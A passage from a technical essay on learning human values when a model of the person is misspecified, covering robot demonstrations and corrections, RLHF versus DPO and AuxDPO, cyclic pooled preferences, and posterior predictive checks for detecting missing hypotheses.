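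The cup robot shows why a long list may not be enough. Because of a shelf, the person can guide the arm past the laptop at 10 or 40 centimetres but no further. They want distance, so they choose 40. With β at 10, the robot compares the true weight on distance, 2 per metre, with −2. If it thinks the options were 40, 60 and 90 centimetres, it sees the person choose the closest path, and the odds move about 22,000 to 1 in favour of −2. Adding the overlooked 10-centimetre path reduces this to 55 to 1, still in favour of the wrong weight.

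Making the robot uncertain about which paths were open works better. Suppose it gives a 1 percent probability to only the 10- and 40-centimetre paths having been open, and 99 percent to the full list of four. The same demonstration now favours the true weight by about 4 to 1, because someone who wants distance would almost certainly choose the 40-centimetre path from the short list and almost never from the long one. In this example, applying Cromwell's rule to the person's options as well as their values reverses the conclusion, even though the short list has a probability of only 1 percent.

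Sometimes a person picks an option that the robot's model had excluded as impossible. Freedman and colleagues treat this as clear proof of an error and recommend that the robot fall back on a safe behaviour. Setting a minimum likelihood would hide this evidence unless the program also records such choices.

A robot can also be wrong about why someone chose a demonstration. Some people just do the task, while others exaggerate to teach. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Milli and Dragan showed that a robot does worse if it mistakes plain performance for teaching than if it makes the opposite mistake. When in doubt, the robot should assume that the person is just doing the task.

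### Wrong models of the person that still work

Designers won't describe human error exactly, so they need to know which mistakes in the description are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked this out mathematically for learners with unlimited data, using two standards. The weaker standard requires the same behaviour to be best under the learned reward function and the true one, and the stronger requires both functions to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

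| What the robot has wrong | Best behaviour guaranteed? | Full order guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| It assumes perfect choices, and the person errs | no | no |
| The value of β in the noisy-choice model | yes | yes |
| The pattern of errors, though the best actions remain the most likely | yes | no |
| How much less the person values later rewards | no | no |
| How the person's actions affect the world | no | no |

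The result for β follows from the scaling argument above. If the robot's β is half the true value, the robot doubles every weight and predicts the same choices. This works only if the prior includes the doubled weights. If the designer sets β too low and also limits the weights to between −1 and 1, an otherwise harmless error can put the weights the robot needs out of range.

The pattern of human errors matters less if the robot only needs to know the best action. Suppose a person takes the best of three paths 60 percent of the time, the middling one 15 percent and the worst 25 percent. A robot that assumes the noisy-choice model will learn which path is best, but it will rank the worst path second. If a chair blocks the best path, the robot will take the worst one. The robot is also only guaranteed to learn the best action if the person chooses it most often, which the peanut shopper does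 not do.

In a follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace these yes-or-no standards with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. They prove that if the robot is even slightly wrong about how the person discounts later rewards, nobody can guarantee that the learned reward function will be less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance they describe as very large. The same holds for errors about how actions affect the world.

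A tiny error in how much future rewards are discounted can grow large. Suppose a reward function gives 1,000 for picking up a cup and subtracts 1,111.11 one step later. If each step reduces the value of a reward by 10 percent, the penalty is worth 1,000 at pick-up. The two cancel, so the person's behaviour provides no evidence about either. If the reduction is really 9 percent, they leave a loss of about 11, and multiplying both by a thousand raises the loss to about 11,000. The robot's data can't rule out such pairs of rewards and penalties at any size, so its reward function may contain them.

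This is a worst case, and few people's values are like that. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such reward functions might avoid the problem, but they warn that the designer must then be sure not to exclude the true one. A prior can avoid the problem less drastically by giving these functions a small positive probability. The robot's model assigns them the same likelihood as their plainer equivalents, so feedback never raises their odds relative to those equivalents.

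Skalse and Abate also proved that arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can cause large errors under any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, including the noisy-choice model. A person with a laptop weight of 0.01 takes the 50-centimetre detour 50.25 percent of the time, and one with a weight of −0.01 takes it 49.75 percent of the time. A small change in behaviour makes one look like the other, although they prefer opposite paths. Skalse and Abate's measure of the distance between rewards ignores scale, so it treats this error as a complete reversal, even though neither person would much mind it. The result is more worrying when someone shows only a faint preference in the training situations but would feel strongly elsewhere.

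### Better models of error, and their limits

Better models of people do help in practice. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite a 2021 experimental study in which inaccurate models caused large errors and more accurate ones caused smaller errors.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) addresses mistaken beliefs about how the world works. It describes two simulated people who want a robot to reach the same goal, but one believes the robot can move through walls. Each person compares short stretches of the robot's path. The learner assumes that people score a stretch by its reward plus the value they expect from where it ends, given their own beliefs. The learner recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices. Separating what people want from what they expect can therefore remove one source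 of error, at least when people score paths as the learner assumes.

People may also still be learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed strategy. Their choices may not reveal all their preferences, because someone who learns to avoid bad options may never show how they rank those options. If the person follows the noisy-choice model, the error in the learned reward function has an upper limit that depends on how often they visited each situation. But the paper notes that following the model exactly would require perfect estimates of how good each action is, which a person who is still learning doesn't have.

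An AI system can't start with a completely open model of error and learn it from the same choices. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that for any behaviour and any reward function, some way of planning turns that reward function into that behaviour. A person who always takes the detour may like distance from the laptop and choose well, or dislike it and reliably choose the worse option. Preferring simple explanations doesn't settle which is true, because the second differs from the first by little more than two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planning.

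In the noisy-choice model, someone who reliably chooses the worse option has a negative β. The claim that a free β lets the robot learn any direction therefore depends on assuming that β is positive. Suppose a designer follows Cromwell's rule here too, gives negative values of β a probability of 1 percent, and uses a prior on the laptop weight that treats positive and negative values alike. Choices depend only on β times the weight, so after any number of detours the robot is at most 99 percent sure that the person wants the cup away from the laptop. To be more certain, it needs evidence other than choices, such as the person telling it what they want, and an assumption about how often people mean what they say.

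## Choosing a reward model for language models trained on comparisons

Developers also train language models on many thousands of comparisons, in which people or other AI models read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The likelihood is the noisy-choice model with β at 1, which this field calls the Bradley–Terry model. But developers usually state no prior over reward functions. They choose a network and fit its parameters to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The set of functions the network can express therefore serves as the prior's support.

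### Two ways to learn from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as described by Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model to answer questions. Next they collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. The reward model is usually a second language model with a small extra layer, which turns its internal representation of a prompt and an answer into one number, the reward. For each comparison, training tries to reduce

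loss = −ln σ(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1.

Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-reward answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, which is usually the version from before this step:

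objective = average reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference model

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. Most papers call it β, but β already stands for a person's reliability here.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. If a language model could give any probability to any answer, the objective above would have an exact solution:

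new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/λ) / Z

Z makes the probabilities of all the answers to a prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

reward = λ × ln(new probability / reference probability) + λ × ln Z

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. DPO puts these implicit rewards into the loss for comparisons and trains the language model directly on that loss. Suppose λ is 1 and training raises answer A from 30 to 45 percent and lowers answer B from 10 to 5 percent. A's probability has grown by a factor of 1.5 and B's has halved, so the model implicitly predicts that people prefer A by 3 to 1.

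The formula for the new probability has the same shape as Bayes' theorem, with the reference probability in place of the prior. An answer with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that DPO's implicit reward is undefined for such an answer. Language models normally give every answer some probability, though it can be tiny. If λ is 0.1, an answer with a reference probability of 10<sup>−30</sup> needs a reward 6.7 higher to become as likely as one with a reference probability of one tenth. With a gap that large, people would prefer the higher-reward answer by about 800 to 1.

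Which value hypotheses a model can learn depends on the training method. In RLHF, the hypothesis class contains every reward function the reward model can express. In DPO, it contains only the implicit rewards the language model can produce by changing its trainable parameters, so choosing a language model also determines which reward functions are possible.

### How DPO can reverse a preference with unlimited data

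Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what happens when the true reward function is outside DPO's class. Given unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, DPO selects the reward function in its class with the smallest KL divergence from the true preferences, as Berk's theorem would suggest. This divergence is an average over pairs of answers, weighted by how often each pair is compared in the data. These weights can determine which reward function DPO selects, just as the mix of situations determined the result for the cup robot.

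The example has one prompt and three answers, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. People prefer answer 1 to answer 3 in 73 percent of comparisons, answer 2 to answer 1 in 73 percent, and answer 2 to answer 3 in 88 percent. The language model has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities in the ratio e<sup>θ</sup> to e<sup>−θ</sup> to 1. In the reference model, θ is zero, so each answer has a probability of one third.

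Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards for answers 1, 2 and 3 are λθ, −λθ and 0. Raising θ increases answer 1's reward and decreases answer 2's, and lowering θ does the reverse. Answer 3's reward always stays between the other two, so no value of θ ranks it last, where the true order puts it.

Suppose most of the data compare answers 1 and 3. People usually prefer answer 1, and the model can fit this preference only by raising θ, which makes answer 2, the best one, less likely. The table shows the results for λ = 1. In the second row, 90 percent of comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, and each of the other pairs gets 5 percent.

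| Training | Answer 1 (reward 2) | Answer 2 (reward 3) | Answer 3 (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly comparing answers 1 and 3 | 54% | 16% | 30% | 1.87 |
| DPO, comparing all pairs equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO reverses people's preference between answers 1 and 2 and leaves them worse off than if nobody had trained the model. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited, correctly labelled data and perfect optimisation. If the other two pairs are equally common, the reversal happens whenever comparisons between answers 1 and 3 make up more than about 65 percent of the data.

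RLHF avoids the reversal here because its reward model is separate from the language model. A reward model that can assign any rewards to the three answers will learn the true differences between them. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best θ given those rewards. If it finds the optimum, it can't lower the average reward, since leaving θ at zero is always an option and incurs no penalty. But this guarantee depends on an accurate reward model. If the reward model couldn't express the true rewards either, it would learn the nearest ones it could express. The advantage of RLHF is that developers can make the reward model more flexible without changing the language model they want to train.

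Most of the analysis by Gopalan and colleagues applies when λ is large, which keeps the trained model close to the reference model. The implicit rewards are then nearly linear in the parameters, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ. In the three-answer example they are exactly linear apart from the shared constant, so the reversal occurs at any λ. A large λ still limits how far the average reward falls, and at λ = 10 it drops only from 2.00 to 1.98.

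### AuxDPO

The repair that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, uses the fact that RLHF ignores some differences between reward functions. When λ is large, adding the same amount to the rewards of answers 1 and 2 has almost no effect on the best θ, because θ only trades one of those answers off against the other. The true rewards can therefore be split into two parts:

(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1)

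The language model can express the first part, and the second does not affect which θ is best. Ordinary DPO fits θ to both parts, which is how the comparisons with answer 3 move θ away from its best value.

AuxDPO adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every answer in the data. It restricts these numbers to combinations that would not change the RLHF solution. In the example, they absorb the second part and leave θ at −0.5/λ, regardless of which pairs are most common. With λ at 10, θ is −0.050, close to the RLHF value of −0.053. With λ at 1, θ is −0.5, while the RLHF value is about −1.0. The approximation is rough in this case, but the average reward still rises to 2.20.

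The finished language model doesn't use the extra numbers, so AuxDPO can't enable it to express the true reward function. But AuxDPO can keep the part the model can't express from distorting the rest. A similar distortion occurred when the cup robot accounted for pushes away from the person's body by putting a large weight on the laptop.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by another AI model, and then gave it exam questions from MMLU-Pro. The model answered 25.4 percent correctly before training, 27.1 percent after DPO, 32.6 percent after the better of two other DPO variants, and 39.3 percent after AuxDPO. When they trained it on MMLU-Pro questions instead, it answered 46.6 percent correctly after DPO and 52.0 percent after AuxDPO. They list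 results for ten subjects. Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered the model's score in five of them, including biology, history and law, while AuxDPO raised it in all ten.

Models trained with AuxDPO scored the preferred answer above the rejected one more often than models trained with DPO in all 12 combinations of model, test and training data, though another variant beat AuxDPO in one.

These are substantial gains, but performance on an exam with fixed correct answers is weak evidence that a method has learned what people value. The comparisons also leave out RLHF, which AuxDPO is meant to approximate. DPO may also be only modestly worse in practice. According to Lambert, several studies found that reinforcement learning did slightly better than DPO, but the choice among DPO-like methods matters far less than the starting model and the data.

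### When no single reward function fits

Gopalan and colleagues assume that some reward function generated the comparisons. When developers pool many people's judgements, there may be no such function.

Suppose that three equally large groups rank three answers in different orders: 1, 2, 3 for the first group, 2, 3, 1 for the second, and 3, 1, 2 for the third. Each group is consistent, but in the pooled data two-thirds of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with these proportions to show that a single reward function can't express every set of pooled preferences. Odds of 2 to 1 require a reward difference of ln 2, or 0.69, so the differences around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but the differences around a cycle of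 any three numbers add up to zero.

A single reward function does best by giving all three answers the same reward. It then predicts an even split for every pair, which adds 0.057 nats of loss per comparison.

Dong and colleagues also studied the embedding, the list of numbers with which a network represents a prompt and answer before turning them into a reward. Like outcomes with identical features, answers with the same embedding must get the same reward. The excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of a perfect predictor, splits exactly into two parts:

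excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. The agreement cost comes from fitting one reward function to the preferences that the embedding preserves.

Suppose an embedding represents answers 1 and 3 identically. Answer 1 beats answer 2 two-thirds of the time and answer 3 beats it one-third of the time, so together they beat it half the time. The cycle disappears, and all 0.057 nats are embedding loss. If the embedding instead distinguishes all three answers, the embedding loss is zero, but the cycle reappears and the agreement loss is 0.057 nats, so the total is unchanged.

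Dong and colleagues measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings (Sushi) and human judgements of chatbot answers (MT-Bench). As they added dimensions to the embedding, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, both for explicit reward models and for DPO's implicit rewards. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so they concluded that a richer embedding can make a reward model worse.

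That conclusion seems too strong. If a richer embedding preserves every distinction that a coarser one makes, as their theory assumes, a reward model built on it can assign the same rewards as one built on the coarser embedding. The lowest achievable loss therefore can't rise. Where the measured total did rise, it was probably because the fitted rewards weren't the best available. In the DPO measurements, for instance, they kept the language model fixed instead of retraining it for each embedding. A richer embedding can't remove the loss caused by a cycle, but that isn't a reason to prefer a coarser one.

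They also proved that training the embedding and the reward model together over repeated rounds can fail to reduce either part of the loss. In their set-up, each round makes high-reward answers more common in the next round's data, and the process stops changing only when every answer in the data has the same reward. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss rose. But their update has no penalty that keeps the language model close to a fixed reference, so the result doesn't directly apply to ordinary RLHF.

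Preferences that aren't cyclic can also have this problem. Suppose people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 2 to 3, and 1 to 3, each by 60 percent to 40. The order is consistent, but if the reward differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3 each produce 60 percent, together they produce a 69 percent preference for 1 over 3. The best-fitting reward function predicts 57 percent for 1 over 2, 57 for 2 over 3, and 63 for 1 over 3. It gets the order right and the strengths slightly wrong, which is much less serious than failing to rank the answers at all.

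Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure both problems with one quantity, which they call triangle-curl. They add up the log-odds around each triangle of three answers, square the sum, and average over triangles. The average is zero only if a single reward function fits the preferences exactly. Otherwise, the best reward function of any kind has an excess loss of at most one twenty-fourth of the triangle-curl. For the two-thirds cycle, this limit is 0.060 nats per comparison between different answers, close to the actual excess loss of 0.057.

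### Disagreement between groups

A single reward function can fit the pooled comparisons without describing any user's preferences. Suppose that 60 percent of users strongly prefer blunt advice, by a reward difference of 4, and the other 40 percent prefer gentle advice just as strongly. With β at 1, blunt advice wins about 60 percent of comparisons. The reward model therefore scores blunt advice 0.39 higher, just as it would if every user slightly preferred it. Strong optimisation would then give blunt advice to everyone, including the 40 percent who strongly prefer gentle advice.

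The ranking can also depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to B. But if each pair is compared equally often, a single reward function puts B first, because B wins 70 percent of its comparisons and A wins 60 percent. Removing C from the data puts A first. Dong and colleagues cite a proof that the Bradley–Terry loss orders answers by this kind of average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. B may well be a reasonable compromise, but developers should know that its lead over A depends on including C.

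One alternative to giving each answer a single number is a general preference model, which takes two answers together and predicts which one people will prefer, so it can represent a cycle. Since it may not produce a ranking, developers need another way to choose answers. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed and Raheja and Pochhi describe, the goal is a language model whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other model. For the two-thirds cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. But this method doesn't protect minorities. If blunt advice wins 60 percent of comparisons and gentle advice is the only alternative, the solution is to be blunt with everyone.

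Distributional preference learning, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, instead estimates a range of rewards for each answer. In the advice example, it could show that bluntness has a high reward for some people and a low one for others. An assistant could then ask a user which style they prefer.

However, comparisons alone may not contain enough information for this. If each person compares blunt and gentle advice only once, and the records don't identify them, the data look the same whether 60 percent of people strongly prefer one style or everyone slightly prefers it. Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons can't identify how preferences vary across annotators, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Another option is to record who made each comparison. Over repeated comparisons, someone with a strong preference picks the same style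 nearly every time, while someone with a slight preference often switches. Without such evidence, a distributional model's account of the disagreement depends on its assumptions.

### What a larger network would fix

Large neural networks can approximate almost any function, which reduces but does not remove the need to worry about what they exclude. RLHF and DPO usually have no stated prior, but it still helps to distinguish hypotheses given a probability of exactly zero from those given a vanishingly small one.

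| What training misses | Comparable to | Does a larger network help? | Do more comparisons help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled preferences that no single reward function fits | Exact zero | No | No |
| Values that depend on something missing from the input, such as who is asking | Exact zero | No | No |
| A reward function that the trainable parameters can't express | Exact zero | Yes | No |
| A reward function that the network can express but training hasn't found | Vanishing mass | Not necessarily | Yes, if they are relevant |

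A larger network doesn't help with a cycle because it still gives each answer one number. Wills and colleagues prove this by separating the loss due to the network's limited size from the loss due to triangle-curl. For a sufficiently smooth target, a large enough network makes the first loss arbitrarily small, but the second remains. Their proof that the second loss remains assumes that rewards are capped and that preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

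The theorem's guarantee for larger networks is also weak when the input contains many numbers. With 1,000 numbers and the smoothest targets the theorem covers, halving the bound on the error caused by limited network size requires multiplying the network's depth times width by about 2<sup>250</sup>. Real networks may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that a network of practical size can express what people value.

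The exclusions that Gopalan and colleagues describe depend on the size of the network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible answers of 100 tokens, so a language model with 8 billion parameters can't express every way of rewarding them. It may still come close to the reward functions that matter. A developer has even more reason to expect a close fit on the training data alone, because a model with billions of trainable parameters can usually fit almost any rewards for a hundred thousand answers. In that case, a strict version of AuxDPO couldn't change its extra numbers, so it would do the same as DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the strict restriction with a penalty, so their theory explains less of the improvement there.

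A model's limits depend on how many parameters developers train. To save computation, they sometimes train only the last layer or a small set of added parameters, and Gopalan and colleagues found that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in both cases. If developers freeze a reward model's network and train only its final linear layer, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. It then has the same limits as the cup robot's formula, though with thousands of features instead of three.

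Even a network that can express the true reward function may not learn it from a realistic amount of data. For example, the value of not recommending grapefruit to someone taking a drug that interacts with it might matter in only one prompt out of 10,000. A dataset of 50,000 comparisons would then contain about five relevant ones. If people label each of them correctly 75 percent of the time, there is about a 10 percent chance that most of the five labels are wrong. Even five correct labels may have little influence, because developers usually train a reward model on each comparison only once to avoid overfitting, according to Lambert. Collecting a few hundred comparisons about drug interactions could provide more relevant examples, which a larger network would not.

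## Testing whether the true values have been left out

A posterior only compares the hypotheses a learner already has, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that any of them is right. Kruschke (2013) wrote in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* that a posterior shows only which available parameter values are "less bad than the others". To find out whether the true values are missing, a designer has to compare the learner with something outside its posterior, such as a reward function she chose herself or the choices people actually make.

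### Planting a reward function before deployment

The first test uses a simulated user instead of real ones. The designer writes down a reward function that a user might plausibly have, simulates noisy choices made according to it, and gives those choices to the learner. She then checks whether the learner recovers the original reward function.

It makes sense to start with a function inside the hypothesis class. If the cup robot can't recover a laptop weight of 2 per metre from simulated detours, the cause is probably a bug, a poor approximation or too little feedback. The next functions should come from outside the class, so they shouldn't be drawn from the learner's prior, which contains only functions the learner can represent. Better sources are complaints from earlier users, objectives that the designer dropped because the robot couldn't measure them, and awkward variants of ordinary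 preferences, such as a penalty that applies only to full cups. The simulator has to track whatever the planted function depends on, even if the learner can't. For the cup robot, that includes the position of the person's chest.

Comparing weights is no use when the planted function has a weight that the learner lacks, so the designer should compare behaviour instead. In their simulations, Merker and colleagues took the 20 test paths that the learned reward function scored highest and averaged their true reward. They then scaled the result by the gap between the best and worst test paths.

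The result depends on the choice of test paths. If the planted person cares only about their body, the cup robot may again explain their pushes by giving the laptop a large weight. It then picks the better path every time when tested on more pushes of the same kind, but only half the time on paths where distance from the body and distance from the laptop vary independently.

The test should simulate as much feedback as a real user would give, about 100 choices a year for the household in earlier examples. Repeating it with 1,000 and 10,000 choices helps distinguish a tiny prior probability from one of exactly zero, because more choices improve recovery of the true values only if their prior probability is above zero.

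Passing the test gives only limited reassurance. A learner that recovers all 50 planted functions could still fail for up to about 6 percent of users, at the 95 percent confidence level. That bound assumes the designer drew the functions at random from the values real users have, but the 50 will not include a value that nobody thought of.

### Comparing real choices with predicted ones

Once people have given feedback, the designer can run a posterior predictive check. She draws a set of weights from the posterior, simulates the choices a person with those weights would make in the same situations, and calculates a summary of those choices, such as the number of detours. She repeats this about a thousand times and checks where the summary of the real choices falls among the simulated ones. If it lies far outside them, the model is missing something.

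Donald Rubin devised the method in 1984, according to *Posterior Predictive Checks*, a set of lecture notes from Princeton. The notes also quote George Box, who in 1980 assigned Bayesian theory to estimating a model's parameters, assuming the model is adequate, and sampling theory to criticising the model. Sampling theory is used to measure how unusual the data would be if the model were true.

The choice of summary largely determines what the check can find. For example, a person minds a cup passing close to the laptop only when the cup is full, but the robot has a single penalty for full and empty cups. The person takes the detour in 88 of 100 choices with a full cup and 50 of 100 with an empty one. With its best penalty, the robot predicts 69 detours for each. The observed and predicted totals are both 138, so a check on the total finds nothing wrong. A check on the difference between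 the two counts finds a gap of 38, while the simulated gaps are usually within 13 of zero. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a million checks.

The total was bound to match, because the robot had fitted its penalty to it. Some Bayesians dislike posterior predictive checks for this reason, arguing that the checks use the data twice and so have little power to detect errors. Gelman (2016) replied that low power just means the model fits that summary almost automatically. This gives designers a reason to choose summaries that the fitting did not target.

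A summary can also depend on things the reward function leaves out. Pushes away from the person's chest never changed the cup robot's posterior, but its model predicted a push only half the time. Under that model, ten pushes out of ten would have a probability of about one in a thousand, and a hundred out of a hundred about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The designer could notice this from just a record of how often the person overrode the plan. Splitting the record by room, time of day or whether the person was at the desk could then suggest what the reward function is missing.

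An automatic alarm could go off whenever the posterior predictive p-value, the proportion of simulated summaries at least as extreme as the real one, falls below 5 percent. Unlike with an ordinary p-value, this threshold will not generally produce false alarms 5 percent of the time when the model is right. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, considers this a feature and distinguishes exploring how a model misfits from rejecting it at a fixed rate. A designer who wants a fixed rate can choose reward functions that the learner can represent, treat each as the true one, run the check, and set the threshold by how often the alarm goes off.

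Statisticians disagree about how such checks relate to Bayesian reasoning. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue that checking and revising a model fall outside Bayesian confirmation theory. They see good Bayesian practice as closer to proposing a hypothesis, deriving its consequences and trying to refute it. They complain that the opposing view has at best encouraged researchers to compare models without checking them, and has at worst led theorists to discourage checks. Kruschke also considers the checks important, but replied that they can and should be Bayesian. In value learning, applying Bayes' theorem doesn't automatically check the model, so someone has to choose the summary and look at the result.

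### Estimating whether any hypothesis explains the person

Posterior predictive checks work best on a batch of feedback, but a robot in use may have to evaluate a single demonstration or push. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) pointed out that robots which track their uncertainty still only estimate which hypothesis is correct, without checking whether any of them is, and developed a test for this that uses physical corrections. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the test to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*.

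The method treats β, the person's reliability, as unknown and infers it together with the weights:

P(weights, β given behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour given weights, β) × P(weights, β)

The noisy-choice model depends only on the product of β and the weights, so Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1. A low β then means the person's behaviour looks nearly random if those weights are right.

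Suppose the cup robot offers a series of detours that each add 50 centimetres of distance from the laptop. Someone who cares about the laptop takes 95 out of 100, and under the hypothesis that only the laptop matters, the best-fitting β is about 5.9. Someone who is watching their own chest takes 52 out of 100, and the best-fitting β is about 0.16. If every other set of weights also does badly, the robot has no good explanation for the second person. This gives a rule for raising a flag:

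flag if, for every set of weights, the most probable β is below a threshold ε

One hypothesis with a high β is enough to prevent the flag. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting ε by running the method on a few simulated demonstrations, which are in effect planted rewards.

Their robot carried cups from a shelf to a table and measured efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. They considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, all equally probable at the start. They approximated the sum over all possible paths using 1,500 sample paths.

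Three demonstrations show the range of results. In the first, a computer generated the best path for keeping the cup close to the table. The posterior peaked at the correct weights and the highest β. In the second, a person demonstrated the same behaviour by hand. The posterior still peaked at the correct weights, but with a lower β and more probability on the alternatives. In the third, the computer generated the best path for a person who also wanted to keep the cup away from their body, a distance the robot did not measure. The posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. The third demonstration was as skilful as the first, so its low β came from the robot's missing feature rather than clumsiness.

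### What happened with real demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues then recruited 12 people to guide a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop. The robot had the same three features throughout.

| What people tried to do | Result from one demonstration | Result from all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | High β for the right weights in 10 of 12 cases | Right weights, with β near 1 |
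| Keep it away from their body | Low β for all weights | Low β, more clearly |
| Keep it away from their body, from another starting position | High β for the laptop in some cases, low β for all weights in others | Low β, though slightly higher for the laptop |
| Keep it close to the table | No clear peak | Right weights, with a fairly high β |

The results in the first two rows came out as planned. In the first row, two demonstrations came too close to the laptop, which lowered the combined β below the 100 that a single good demonstration produced.

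The third row shows the more dangerous failure. From the new starting position, some of the demonstrated paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the people who gave those demonstrations cared about the laptop. Other people took a short route that ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations kept the combined β low. A robot taught only by someone in the first group would not have detected that the true values were missing from its hypotheses.

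In the fourth row, the robot did measure the relevant distance, but added it up along the whole path. The best path by that measure drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which feels more natural, but the robot treated this as a mistake. This was arguably a real misfit between what people meant by "close to the table" and how the formula defined it.

### Judging a single push

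A correction provides less information than a demonstration, and the robot has to respond while it is still moving. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how efficient the push was:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (size of push² − size of smallest sufficient push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, λ is the weight the person puts on saving effort, and the smallest sufficient push is the gentlest one that would have changed the measured features by the same amount. Suppose k is 7, λ is 1 and the push has size 10. The estimate is 0.36 if a push of size 9.5 would have been enough, and 0.04 if a push of size 4 would have been enough. Someone who pushes sideways to protect their chest may lower the cup a little by accident, but a much gentler push could have lowered it as far, so the robot should doubt that they meant to lower it.

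To test this, Bobu and colleagues had 12 more people each make single corrections to the cup's height, its distance from the person or its angle. The robot did not learn during these trials. They then calculated what β would have been if the robot had or had not measured the feature being corrected. The estimates were significantly higher when it had (p = 0.0017) and close to zero when it had not. But a difference between averages doesn't establish how often the test would misjudge a single correction, and the estimates varied widely when the robot had measured the feature.

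The test is useful because, in the same data, corrections aimed at an unmeasured feature still noticeably changed the measured ones. A robot that trusted every push would have learned something false from those corrections.

In the final method, the robot uses these trials to convert each estimate of β into a probability that its features explain the push. An ordinary learner shifts its weights by a fixed multiple of the change in features. The new method scales that shift down when that probability is low and leaves the weights unchanged when it is zero.

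Bobu and colleagues compared the two methods in a study with another 12 participants, ten of whom had a technical background. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in two others. For each fault, the robot measured the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Participants first saw the faulty path and the path they were supposed to teach, then corrected the robot by hand. They did each task with both methods, without knowing how either worked.

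| Outcome | Feature measured | Feature not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Regret (gap between the features of the actual and the ideal path) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the new method (p = 0.001) |
| How far the weights wandered during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Less with the new method (p = 0.0025) |

In a questionnaire, participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but not that the robot understood them better or did the task more as they wanted. This makes sense, because the method stops a robot from learning the wrong lesson but can't teach it the right one. The results are encouraging, though 12 participants are too few to rule out that the method does modestly worse when the feature is present.

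### Why a flexible learner can hide an exclusion

Bobu and colleagues think the biggest limitation of their work is that a robot can lack the right hypothesis and still explain the person's behavior fairly well. The robot then mistakes the missing hypothesis for slight noise. This happens more often when the hypothesis class is more expressive.

Suppose a person chooses between pairs of paths for reasons unrelated to any measured feature, and the measured features vary freely from pair to pair. The table shows how quickly the problem grows, giving the calculated probability that some set of weights fits every choice perfectly.

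| Choices observed | 3 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 50% |
| 40 | practically 0 | 0.05% |

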